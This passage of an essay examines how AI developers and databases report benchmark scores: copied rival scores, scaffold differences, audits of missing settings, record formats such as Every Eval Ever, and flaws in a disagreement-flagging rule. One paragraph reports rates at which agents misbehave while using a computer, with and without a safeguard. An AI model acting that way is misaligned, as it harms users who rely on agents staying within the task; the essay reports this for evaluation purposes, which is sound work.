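A methodology document explains how a developer produced or obtained the scores in its launch table. Google's document for Gemini 3.5 Flash covers 13 benchmarks. Its general rule is that rival scores come from the rivals themselves, at their highest reasoning settings if those results exist. The notes on individual benchmarks then list the exceptions. Together they let a reader work out who tested which model:

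| Who tested Gemini | Who tested the rivals | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| An outside organisation | The same organisation | MCP Atlas, Finance Agent v2, GDPval-AA, Blueprint Bench 2, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Google | Google | MRCR v2 |
| Google | Google for one rival, the developers for the rest | CharXiv Reasoning, MMMU-Pro |
| Google | Whoever submitted to the public leaderboard | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Google | The developers | SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld-Verified, Humanity's Last Exam |
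| The benchmark's makers | The developers | Toolathlon |

Only the first two rows, which cover six benchmarks, have the same tester for every model, so they are the safest for comparing models. The other seven can still be useful when the gap is large, but a lead of a few points could easily come from differences in protocol.

Google also gives the settings behind some of its scores. For example, its MMMU-Pro score averages results from two versions of the test, one with ten answer options and one that presents the questions as images. A reader who found a different score elsewhere could check whether it covered only one version.

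Such a document can also explain empty cells. In its document for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google left out Claude Opus 4.6's scores on two science and mathematics contests because that model had returned empty replies, and a GPT-5.2 score because requests kept timing out. Counting those failures as wrong answers would have made Gemini look better without measuring the other models' abilities.

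The Gemini 3.5 Flash document still omits the reasoning effort for Gemini itself, and its notes contain no standard errors. It also doesn't describe the protocols behind the copied scores. For example, it identifies a rival as the source of that rival's SWE-Bench Pro score but doesn't give the scaffold or the number of runs. A reader can tell which rows mix protocols but not how much the mixing affects the comparison.

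Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives more detail on several benchmarks. Google's note on Humanity's Last Exam is a single sentence, but Anthropic names the tools, the token limit and the model judge, and lists the websites it blocked to stop the model looking up answers. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic gives the scaffold, the number of runs and the standard errors. It also checks its results against the public leaderboard. Anthropic got 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, and the leaderboard had 51.8% and 44.5%. The close match is reassuring because other people ran the leaderboard's tests.

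On Toolathlon, Anthropic's scores for two older models were about three points above the leaderboard's. Anthropic explains that the leaderboard's software sometimes produced no attempt, including in 11 of 324 cases for one model, and that the leaderboard counts these as failures. Without that note, Anthropic would appear to have exaggerated its scores.

Yet the same system card doesn't name the scaffold behind Fable 5.1's DeepSWE score, so a card that gives details for one benchmark may omit them for another. The details can also be wrong. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level it had given for one of the model's best results.

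Footnotes can also help readers compare scores. OpenAI's table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on a test of attacking recently discovered browser flaws, next to 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra. A footnote explains that Sol repeatedly reached the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra is clearly ahead either way, but its score is about seven times Sol's score in the table and about 3.4 times the one in the footnote.

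### A standard scaffold or each model's own?

Some testers run every model in the same scaffold, as Datacurve does for DeepSWE and the company Proximal does for FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering tasks. This keeps differences in tuning out of the ranking. Researchers need this kind of comparison to tell whether a new training method improved a model.

A shared scaffold may suit some models much better than others, because developers train models to work with particular tools. DeepSeek R1, for example, repeatedly failed with Epoch AI's tools. Meta warns that the tools and prompts in its own tests may not get the best results from other companies' models. Artificial Analysis promises identical conditions for all models but makes exceptions. It uses a developer's recommended temperature if there is one, and lets each reasoning model write replies up to the maximum length its developer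 allows.

Testing each model in its own scaffold measures the model and scaffold together. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row, Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% in Codex. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between those two products. It is less useful to a company that wants to put one of the models into its own software, because part of the 15-point gap may come from the scaffolds.

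A model's own scaffold also needs to be available to outsiders, which Google's internal version of Antigravity was not.

Developers can publish a score from each kind of scaffold instead of choosing one. Suppose model A scores 60% in a standard scaffold and 64% in its own, while model B scores 58% and 70%. A is slightly ahead when both use the standard scaffold, but B is clearly ahead as a finished product. Anyone planning to use B in other software can also see that they shouldn't expect 70%. A developer would hide all this by publishing only the higher score for its own model beside standard-scaffold scores for its rivals.

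In its launch table, OpenAI printed only the 99.9% that GPT-6 Astra scored on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own scaffold. It said in a footnote that it had changed two settings to match real-world use. The same row lists 30.2% for Opus 5. If OpenAI had also printed Astra's 62.7% from the neutral scaffold, readers could have seen that Astra was well ahead even without OpenAI's changes, and how much those changes helped.

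OpenAI published both kinds of result in a test of how often agents misbehave while using a computer. In a generic scaffold, the rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.4% for Astra and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. With Auto-review, a safeguard that Codex users normally have, Sol's rate fell to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. The generic results allow a rough comparison between companies, although OpenAI notes that each provider's own safeguards and tools still differ. The Auto-review results are closer to what a Codex user would experience, where Sol's rate is about a fifth of its generic one.

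The main drawback is the extra testing. DeepSWE's usual four runs take 452 attempts per model, so testing a second scaffold just as thoroughly would bring the total to 904. A developer that can't run that many could run the second scaffold once, which adds 113 attempts, and publish that score with a wider margin of error.

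## How much of the needed information is missing from the public record?

Examples from launch tables show that developers leave out settings, but not how often. Four audits published between May and November 2026 tried to measure this, and all found large gaps. Two searched large databases of published scores for empty fields, and the other two examined a few dozen papers in detail. The most striking percentages come from the databases, where a field can be empty even if the setting was published elsewhere.

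### Settings needed to repeat a test

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations, through evaluation tools' files, copies of leaderboards and volunteers' contributions. The researchers grouped them into 50,461 entries, each covering one model, one benchmark (or part of one) and one measure, such as accuracy. They then checked whether each entry included the settings needed to rerun the test. They required only the temperature and token limit for ordinary benchmarks, but also a plan of the evaluation and its limits for agent benchmarks.

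At least one of these settings was missing from 48,698 entries (96.5%). The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent entries included a plan or limits.

Even the 3.5% of entries that report both settings may be impossible to repeat, because repeating a test also requires the prompt and the rule for finding the answer in the model's output. A missing token limit is more worrying than a missing temperature, since temperature made little difference in Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond tests.

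The percentage also depends on what the database contains. On the project's website, Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of the 134,652 entries are missing a setting. The website counts only the settings that apply to each test, while the paper required a temperature and token limit for every test. The lower figure could come from the extra entries or the different rule, so it isn't evidence that developers have become more open.

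### Two ways to average

Reuel and colleagues took their data on test runs from Every Eval Ever, the database that Batzner and colleagues built. The two audits therefore overlap, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Batzner and colleagues found that, averaged across the 31 reporting formats in the database, 23% of records stated the temperature, 23% the token limit and 27% the serving platform (the company or service that ran the model). These averages give each format equal weight. When the researchers counted every record equally instead, more than 98% did not state the platform.

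Both calculations are correct. Suppose a database holds 900 records in one format, none of which names a platform, and 100 in another, all of which do. Then 10% of all records name a platform, but the average of the two formats' rates is 50%. The real database is also lopsided, because 71% of its records come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers.

The average over records is the rate to expect for a record picked at random, while the average over formats is the rate for a typical format. Comparing one with the other can mislead. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that "model providers" identified the platform 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. The first figure is an average over records and the second is an average over formats, so temperature appears to be about ten times better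 documented than the platform. When both are averaged over formats, temperature is documented slightly less often than the platform, at 23% against 27%.

The phrase "model providers" is also misleading. The largest source after alphaXiv is Hugging Face, which ran its leaderboards independently of most of the developers whose models appeared on them. Many of the blanks therefore belong to scores that the model's developer neither produced nor published.

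### How well benchmarks are documented

Reuel and colleagues also checked how much information the database contains about each benchmark, using a list of 28 fields that includes the benchmark's purpose, scoring method and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of this information.

This figure mainly reflects how the project collected its data, rather than how much benchmark makers explain. Many of the fields come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a program that uses a language model to summarise a benchmark's published documentation. The researchers had these summaries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so most fields for the other 424 stayed empty no matter what the makers had published.

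The paper reports GPT-5 results on 118 benchmarks. The 64 with a summary were 93% complete, and the other 54 were 11% complete. Two thirds of all benchmarks in the database have no summary, so the median, equivalent to three of 28 fields, almost certainly falls among them. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has a summary and 26 completed fields. The other two fields, a link to a plan published before testing and whether the benchmark is still in use, are blank for every benchmark in the database.

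A high percentage doesn't guarantee good documentation either. Auto-BenchmarkCards checks that its summaries are accurate, but an accurate summary can still leave out the most important limitation.

### One reporting party for almost every score

The database has results for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported results. A reader who doubts one of those scores usually has no second score to compare it with.

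Coverage is much better on popular benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations. The overall share of model-benchmark pairs with only one reporting party may also be somewhat too high, because different sources use different names for the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names and found that their software had matched 98.3% of the model names correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmark names. If the software treats two names for one benchmark as two benchmarks, it counts a pair with two reporting parties as two pairs with one each.

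The paper gives two very different rates of disagreement between parties, 7.2% and 51.9%. In both cases, scores disagree if they differ by more than 5% of the scale, which is 5 points for a percentage. The rates differ because they divide by different things:

- **7.2%** is the share of all pairs with more than one reporting party. There are about 900 of these pairs, and about 65 contain a disagreement.
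- **51.9%** is the share of cases in which several organisations reported a score on the same measure. There are 181 such cases, and the scores disagree in 94 of them. One pair can include several cases, which is how 94 disagreements fit into about 65 pairs.

Two parties often report different measures, or different parts of a benchmark, so their results can't be compared. The 181 cases belong to at most 181 pairs, so at least about 700 other pairs are counted in the 7.2% figure as having no disagreement only because nobody could check.

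The 51.9% is therefore the better guide to how often organisations disagree when they measure the same thing, but it is still rough because the cases are few, they aren't a random sample, and the 5-point rule doesn't account for chance. Under the assumptions in Miller's example, two single runs of the same model on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five.

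Some of the disagreements may also come from testing different models. On MMLU-Pro, the database has a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" from Hugging Face and 61.8% from the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the two organisations could easily have tested different ones. The disagreement over GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is harder to dismiss. The scores range from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis, a gap far too wide to be chance. The testers may have used different levels of reasoning effort, but readers can't tell without the settings.

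### Twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still weren't sure which score to cite.

They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, along with the benchmarks' official code pages. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older sets of fixed questions or programming problems. In each of five fields, they gave each paper 0 (information absent), 0.5 (partially disclosed) or 1 (fully disclosed).

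| Field | What the paper should state | Agent benchmarks | Older static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, task set and version of the grading code | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling settings, number of attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
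| Cost | Tokens, time or money used | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Mean** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a score took one attempt or a search through a thousand. AgentBench, which tests agents in eight environments, came closest by reporting the number of calls to the model, but not the tokens or the price.

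The cost scores aren't entirely consistent. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing power used in training. The SWE-bench paper also reported training time but got zero because it didn't give the cost of the test itself. Giving MBPP zero too would lower the static mean from 0.66 to 0.59, still well above 0.38.

The gap comes from cost, benchmark identity and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly blame it on the scaffold field, which applies only to agents, but their scores don't support this. The agent papers averaged 0.44 in that field, above their overall mean, so leaving it out would lower the mean to 0.36.

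They were also strict about the scaffold field, giving full marks only for a *digest*, a code calculated from a container's contents that changes if anything inside changes. No agent paper gave one. Several instead gave a tag, a label that the maintainers can later move to a different container.

A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. Three half-point changes would move the agent mean by less than 0.04, so disagreement between auditors matters less than the choice of papers. Twelve famous papers aren't a representative sample. These papers also introduced benchmarks, while most scores readers see come from later launch documents and leaderboards. The SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20, partly because it came out before most of the scaffolds that people now use with the benchmark.

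### Forty reports on new models

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) studied how developers obtain their rivals' scores, using 40 technical reports from 2020 to 2026 on models with downloadable weights. Türkoğlu drew them at random from the 64 reports that met the study's criteria and were linked from Hugging Face's main software library.

Developers reran all the rival models under one setup in only eight reports. In another 22, they took some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere, though in 19 of these they also reran some rivals. In most of the remaining ten, the study found no statement about where the scores came from.

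Sometimes a developer has no choice, because it can't run a rival's model, but readers still need to know which scores it copied.

Türkoğlu had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answer the same questions about every report and support their answers with quotations. A program checked that the quotations were real, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The first two models agreed on 85% of reports for the questions about rerunning and 82% for those about copying. No human has checked the answers, and a real quotation doesn't prove that a model interpreted it correctly. With only 40 reports, a few mistakes could noticeably change the counts, though probably not the finding that full reruns are uncommon.

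The study may also make developers look better than they are. It could only include models with a linked paper, which left out 80 of the library's 171 model designs. It doesn't cover closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 either.

### Does an empty field mean that nobody disclosed the setting?

An empty field in the database is only weak evidence that a developer deliberately withheld a setting. The developer may have kept it private, or may have published it in a footnote or system card that nobody copied into the database. Evaluation Cards goes further in its guide for journalists, describing an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made".

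In their audit, Reuel and colleagues compared 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that had both first-party and third-party results. On average, the third-party results included 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for the first-party results. The researchers concluded that more information is missing when developers report on their own models.

The rate of zero more likely reflects how the database collects first-party results than a complete absence of published settings. With two settings for each of 180 pairs, a single stated temperature would have raised the average to about 0.3%, and developers do sometimes publish these settings. OpenAI's paper on Codex gives the temperatures behind its HumanEval scores, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives the token limit for Humanity's Last Exam. These examples may not be among the 180 pairs, but it would be surprising if no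 developer had published either setting for any of them.

The difference between 0.0% and 16.6% could have the same cause. Independent testers often use public evaluation tools, and the database can import those tools' run records with the settings included. Developers mostly publish tables and long documents, where it is easy to copy a score without its settings.

One of the paper's examples, a record of GPT-4o's results on a group of HELM tests, shows how settings get lost. The record includes a score of 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, but the printed entry has no temperature or token limit and lists the HELM version as "unknown". The record came from a leaderboard summary file. HELM's full run files contain the temperature and token limit, and Batzner and colleagues have a program that copies them. The same test can therefore look documented or undocumented depending on which file someone imported.

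Results from Artificial Analysis have a similar problem. The program that imports them collects scores, prices and speeds, but Artificial Analysis explains its rules for temperature and reply length on a separate methodology page. The "evaluation plan" missing from every agent entry appears to be part of Inspect's run records, so a leaderboard that uses other software may have nothing by that name, even if it publishes its scaffold and limits.

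Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit provides a rough comparison, because they looked for settings in the papers themselves. They found that benchmark papers commonly report the temperature, and that eleven of the twelve gave at least some model settings. In the database, 93.9% of entries had no temperature. The contrast suggests that some of the database's blanks are settings that were published but not recorded there, though the two samples are too different to show how many.

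Their audit also shows that how much information seems to be missing depends on where someone looks. The code page had more of the relevant details than the paper for the benchmarks OSWorld and MLE-bench, while the paper had more for Mind2Web. They scored OSWorld and MLE-bench using only the abstract and the code page because the web versions of the papers failed to load. Those two scores, both 0.30, may therefore be too low for the same reason as the database figures.

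Still, poor copying can't explain all the gaps, because some information is missing from the original documents too. In Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity audit, the benchmarks' own documentation left out half of the settings, and Google's notes on Humanity's Last Exam leave out the prompt and the judge. *Evaluation Cards* cites an earlier, similarly named proposal, *EvalCards* (2025), which examined several model releases and also found important details missing or inconsistent.

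Reuel and colleagues come closest to answering the objection when they argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is probably true, but another platform that copied the same tables would also lose the footnotes. They acknowledge that the database is incomplete and that the missing results probably differ from the ones it has. They report checking the accuracy of name matching, but describe no similar check on whether the empty settings were really unpublished.

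Evaluation Cards sensibly never fills a gap with a guess, which keeps invented settings out of the database. But it labels every blank "not reported", when "not found in the source we used" would be more accurate. The project's website lists "Gaps are data" among its principles and explains that every record has a link for submitting corrections. A developer whose settings are in a system card can ask for them to be added, but this leaves other people to find the mistakes.

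The 96.5% is best read as an upper limit on how often the basic settings behind these scores are unpublished, and the true share could be much lower. For someone who relies on the database, a setting buried in a long system card is almost as hard to use as one that was never published. The database's maintainers can add buried settings by reading more documents, but only the tester can supply unpublished ones.

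Someone could check this directly by reading the launch post, footnotes and system card for each of the 180 first-party results and counting how many state a temperature or a token limit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their audit to take about an hour per paper. At that rate, the check would take at most 180 hours, and probably far fewer, because one system card often covers many benchmarks.

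## What should be reported alongside a score?

Testers probably have most of the unpublished settings in their files, so closing the reporting gap partly means deciding which ones to publish and in what form. Researchers have been proposing standard formats since at least 2019. With the newest, testers can import settings directly from an evaluation tool's run records instead of typing them into a form.

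### From model cards to results for every question

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that describe a model and how well it performs. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* still recommends them as an overview of a model from its author's perspective. But the original template doesn't connect each score to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring rule, as *EvalCards* points out, so a developer can fill in a model card correctly and still publish a percentage without those details.

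*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argued that overall scores hide too much. One of its recommendations, as summarised in the Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research*, is that researchers should release a model's result on every question so that outsiders can do their own analysis. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell gave the example of a chatbot that scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. It may still fail at tasks that lawyers do every day, and the score doesn't show which ones.

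Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 legal questions right. One makes mistakes in every area of law, while the other gets all 20 criminal-law questions wrong and everything else right. A criminal lawyer should prefer the first model but couldn't know this from the scores.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for item-level data to be released in a standard format. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of 10 million answers to 155,000 benchmark questions.

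### Cards for models, tests and runs

The recent proposals have confusingly similar names, but they document different things:

| Proposal | What one document covers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCards (November 2025) | One model, across many benchmarks | Languages tested, safety results and a way to challenge claims |
| Eval Factsheets (December 2025) | One test | A questionnaire about how the test works |
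| Every Eval Ever (February 2026) | One run | Settings and results in a format that software can read |
| Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | One model or benchmark, with results from many testers | Warnings about missing settings and conflicting scores |

*EvalCards* draws on a review of 68 papers about reporting problems and concludes that a report should let researchers repeat the tests, be easy to find and understand, and make someone responsible for its claims. To meet the responsibility requirement, a developer would link to a form for disputing a score, name the team that handles disputes and publish deadlines for replying.

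The researchers tried to fill in their card for three models and had trouble with each. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found scores on 13 benchmarks but couldn't establish the scoring rule or the prompting method for any of them. Qwen3's developers listed 119 training languages in their launch post but didn't clearly state which ones they had tested. For OLMo 2, the only safety result was an average over six datasets, which could hide a serious weakness on one of them.

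The card has its own weaknesses. Its benchmark table has columns for the scoring rule and the type of prompt, but none for the temperature, the token limit or the number of runs, which a developer would have to put in the footnotes. The table also separates scores from prompts without solved examples from scores that used "alternative prompting", and the researchers put a score under "alternative prompting" when they couldn't tell which kind of prompt a developer had used. They did this for all 13 benchmarks on the Gemini card, so a reader could easily think that Google had used a special prompt on every one.

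*Eval Factsheets* (2025) documents the test rather than the model. Its questionnaire has sections on context, scope, structure, method and alignment, and the researchers completed it for three different kinds of test: ImageNet (image recognition), HumanEval (programming) and MT-Bench (conversations graded by a model). The makers of a benchmark can explain how it works once, for everyone who uses it. But a factsheet for HumanEval doesn't include the settings a developer used in a particular run, such as the temperature, so each run needs its own record.

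### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

Every Eval Ever is a database of evaluation results and a standard format for recording them. The EvalEval Coalition runs both this project and Evaluation Cards. It is a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, according to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*.

The format has five blocks of information: the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the individual answers. Suppose an independent group called Northgate Lab runs a model called Model A once through GPQA-Diamond, using Inspect, and it gets 153 of the 198 questions right. The main parts of the record might look like this:

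| Field | Value | Question it answers for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| `source_type` | evaluation_run | Did someone run this test, or copy the score from a document? |
| `source_organization_name` | Northgate Lab | Who reported the score? |
| `evaluator_relationship` | third_party | Was the tester independent of the developer? |
| `eval_library` | inspect_ai, with its version | Which evaluation tool produced the score? |
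| `model_info.id` | example/model-a-2026-03 | Which version of the model? |
| `inference_platform` | openrouter | Which service ran the model? |
| `prompt_template` | Full text of the prompt | What did the tester ask the model to do? |
| `temperature` | 1.0 | How much did chance affect each answer? |
| `max_tokens` | *Absent* | Could a limit have cut replies short? (Unknown) |
| `source_data` | GPQA-Diamond, 198 questions | Which questions, and how many? |
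| `metric_config` | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better | What does the number mean? |
| `score` | 0.773 | How well did the model do? |
| `standard_error` | 0.030 | How much could the score owe to luck? |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Link to a file with 198 rows | Where are the individual answers? |

Many scores are ambiguous without the `metric_config` field. Batzner and colleagues give the example of 0.31, which is a good score for toxicity, where lower is better, but a poor one for pass@1.

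The token limit is missing from Northgate's record because the lab didn't supply it. Batzner and colleagues' rule is to leave out an unknown setting and record that it is absent, rather than fill in a likely value.

Batzner and colleagues require each record in their database to include the source, the evaluation tool, the model and at least one score. They made the temperature, token limit, prompt, standard error, date of the run and individual answers optional so that the database could include older results, whose settings may be impossible to recover.

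Three *converters* create records automatically from the files that HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect save. They do more than rename fields:

- The Inspect converter collects the prompt, tools, limits and retry settings, along with the name and instructions of any model judge. It also standardises model names, so that one model doesn't appear as several.
- The HELM converter combines settings, replies and statistics from HELM's separate files.
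- The lm-evaluation-harness converter makes one record for each task. It includes individual answers only if the tester saved them and the person converting the files asks for them.

The lm-evaluation-harness converter makes one exception to the rule about unknown values. If a question has no numerical score, the converter gives it a zero and marks the answer wrong. A researcher using the file to study the model's mistakes could therefore count unscored questions as mistakes. Leaving the score blank would be safer.

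Before a record enters the database, a program checks that it has the required fields and that each value has the right type. It also warns about likely duplicates. These checks can catch a temperature entered as a word, but not a temperature of 1.0 entered for a run that used 0.

The file of individual answers has one row per question. Each row can hold the prompt, the reply, the correct answer, the score, the tokens used and any error. For an agent, it holds the whole conversation, including tool use. Each row also has a *hash*, a code calculated from the text of the question and its correct answer. Identical text always gives the same hash, so questions can be matched even if two testers number them differently. Batzner and colleagues used these hashes to detect the mismatched questions in their HELM rerun.

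Nobody can edit a record once it is in the database, because other researchers may already have used it. A mistaken record stays, with a label, and the correction goes into a new record linked to it. If two testers disagree about a score, the maintainers can mark it as disputed, but they don't decide who is right. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores can therefore both stay, each with the name of the tool that produced it.

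### Community Evals and adoption so far

People choosing a model with downloadable weights are more likely to see a record on its Hugging Face page than in a research database. In February 2026, Hugging Face's *Community Evals* announced a system that lets anyone add a score to a model's page. Benchmark makers can register their benchmark with a file that describes how to run it, and Hugging Face then collects the scores into a leaderboard.

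EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that turns an Every Eval Ever record into a Hugging Face score, which is a small text file that has to name only the benchmark, the task and the value. The converter first checks the model's page for existing scores and flags any that conflict. It can also add a link back to the full record. This arrangement makes sense, because the model page stays simple and a reader who wants the settings can follow the link. But the link is optional, so a score can still appear without any settings.

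Labels on scores also need careful reading. On Hugging Face, a badge shows whether a score came from the model's author, came from someone else or was independently verified. On the coalition's own site, a "verified" checkmark means that an organisation submitted the score through its own account, not that anyone repeated the test.

Model authors can close other people's submissions or hide results on their own pages. This helps against spam, but it lets a developer hide an accurate score it doesn't like.

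The Every Eval Ever database had about 229,000 results by the time the coalition published its guide. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the tests would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the models. Even the upper figure is probably too low, because it is based on replies of about 20 tokens, and reasoning models often write thousands.

However, most of these results came from research papers and leaderboards, not from testers who had adopted the format. Batzner and colleagues list 27 sources, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. The Hugging Face converter covers only four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems). It also skips models that have no page on the site, including closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, whose launch tables get the most attention. The database's size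 shows that a common format can hold many kinds of results, but is weak evidence that developers will use the format themselves.

### The four signals in Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards combines the Every Eval Ever database with benchmark summaries and basic facts about models. Reuel and colleagues designed it after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. The website traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, a claim about "MATH" may be based on the accuracy Artificial Analysis measured on MATH-500.

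The website then calculates four signals:

- **Reproducibility** checks for the basic settings counted in the audit: the temperature and token limit, plus the evaluation tool, plan and limits for an agent.
- **Completeness** measures how many of 28 fields have been filled in for a benchmark. A field with four parts, two of them filled in, counts as half.
- **Provenance** shows whether a score came from the developer or an independent tester and whether anyone else reported one. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark.
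- **Comparability** warns when scores for the same model on the same test are far apart.

Northgate's result would fail the reproducibility check because it doesn't include the token limit. If the lab added the limit, the result would pass even without the prompt, because the formula doesn't check for one. The website's plain-language message for a failed check, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," is therefore misleading, since Northgate did document its prompt. A more accurate message would be that the lab left out a setting needed to repeat the test.

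Completeness gives all 28 fields equal weight, so a missing link to a plan published before testing lowers it as much as a missing scoring rule. It also describes the benchmark rather than the tester, so Northgate could publish everything it knows about its run without changing GPQA-Diamond's completeness much.

### Does the 5% rule find real disagreements?

The comparability signal depends on the spread of the scores:

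spread = (highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

The website flags any spread above 0.05 (5 points for percentage scores), whether the scores come from different testers or from one tester using different setups.

Suppose a second lab tests Model A on GPQA-Diamond and gets 142 questions right, or 71.7%. The two scores are 5.6 points apart, so the website would flag them, even though the labs may have run exactly the same test.

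If Model A has a 77% chance of answering each question correctly, each lab's score has a standard error of 3.0 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √2 × 3.0, or about 4.2 points, so two identical tests would differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. These figures are upper limits for a model that averages 77%, because its scores will vary less between runs if it almost always gets some questions right and others wrong.

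False alarms become more common as more labs report scores, because the rule compares the highest with the lowest. With three labs and the same assumptions, the chance of a flag rises to about half.

The opposite problem occurs on large tests. Suppose two labs get 77% and 74% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions. The difference has a standard error of only about 0.6 points, so a 3-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The labs almost certainly ran different tests, but the website wouldn't flag the scores. It also wouldn't flag scores of 99% and 95%, although the second lab recorded five times as many mistakes.

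A rule based on chance would need a different threshold for each test. At scores around 77%, two runs of an identical test would differ by more than roughly 8 points only 5% of the time if the test had 198 questions. That threshold would fall to roughly 4 points for 1,000 questions and 1 point for 10,000. The Every Eval Ever format already has a field for the standard error, so the website could use this method whenever a tester fills in that field. It could keep the 5-point rule as a separate sign that a difference is large enough to matter in practice.

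Some measures don't suit a percentage rule at all. Perplexity has no upper limit, so 5% of its range has no meaning.

The published formula also groups scores by the tester's relationship to the developer and averages them within each group. Two independent labs would therefore count as one party, and averaging would hide their disagreement. The website's software apparently works differently, because one disagreement the paper cites is between Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact, neither of which developed the model.

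Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not account for chance and uses the same threshold for everything. A flag is still a useful reason to check the settings behind two scores, but it is poor evidence that either tester made a mistake. The lack of a flag also does not reliably show that the scores are comparable.

### Long forms or partial records?

Busy people don't fill in long forms. Reuel and colleagues argue that new forms make developers repeat work they have already done for model cards and system cards, and that developers have rarely adopted this kind of paperwork. *EvalCards* also calls for reports that are easy to write.

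Accepting partial records avoids this problem, but a reader could easily mistake a neat partial record for a complete one. Reuel and colleagues print a real record of a test by the software company Writer, in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The section for the model's settings is empty, although the record lists the tester, the evaluation tool and its version, the copy of the questions and the time of the test to the second.

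I think this dispute is partly about who does the typing.

Testers can report a long list of settings with very little work when a converter can read them from a run record. They should only have to write down what the converter can't get from that record, such as why they left out some tasks and how many other configurations they tried.

None of the converters can supply that last number, because each record describes only one run. If Northgate had tried ten prompts and published the best result, its record could look the same as if it had tried only one. Evaluation Cards also leaves out decisions made before and during testing, because people rarely publish them. This is reasonable for a website that collects existing information, but it means a result can pass the reproducibility check even if it was the luckiest of many attempts.

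### Can a well-documented test still be a bad one?

A tester can document every setting of a test and still measure the wrong thing. SecEval's five-token limit made every request to GPT-5.4 fail. Perfect documentation would not have prevented those failures, though it would have made the mistake easier to find.

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so they don't give letter grades or set a pass mark. But the website puts a percentage on each model's page. The example in the EvalEval Coalition's guide, *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, is 36%, for 14 of 39 items. Filling the gaps makes a claim easier to check, but the claim may still turn out to be wrong, so the guide promises too much when it says that filling them "turns marketing numbers into claims that hold up".

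*Show me science* (2026), a blog post about AI research papers, argues that readers need to see the test itself. For example, if researchers claim to measure fairness in models that process images, readers should be able to look at the images and prompts and decide whether they agree, which they can't do from the settings alone.

Since publishing every question would spoil many tests, a reasonable compromise is to publish a few typical questions with the model's answers and marks, then retire those questions from the test. Readers could then judge the sample for themselves, though it wouldn't prove that the test is good.

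### A minimal list

A short list should include a detail if it can change a score substantially or change what the score means, and the tester can supply it with little effort. By this standard, the reproducibility check leaves out too much, including the rule for finding answers. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, that rule changed one model's score by almost 80 points.

For a static test, such as a set of exam questions, eight items cover the main problems:

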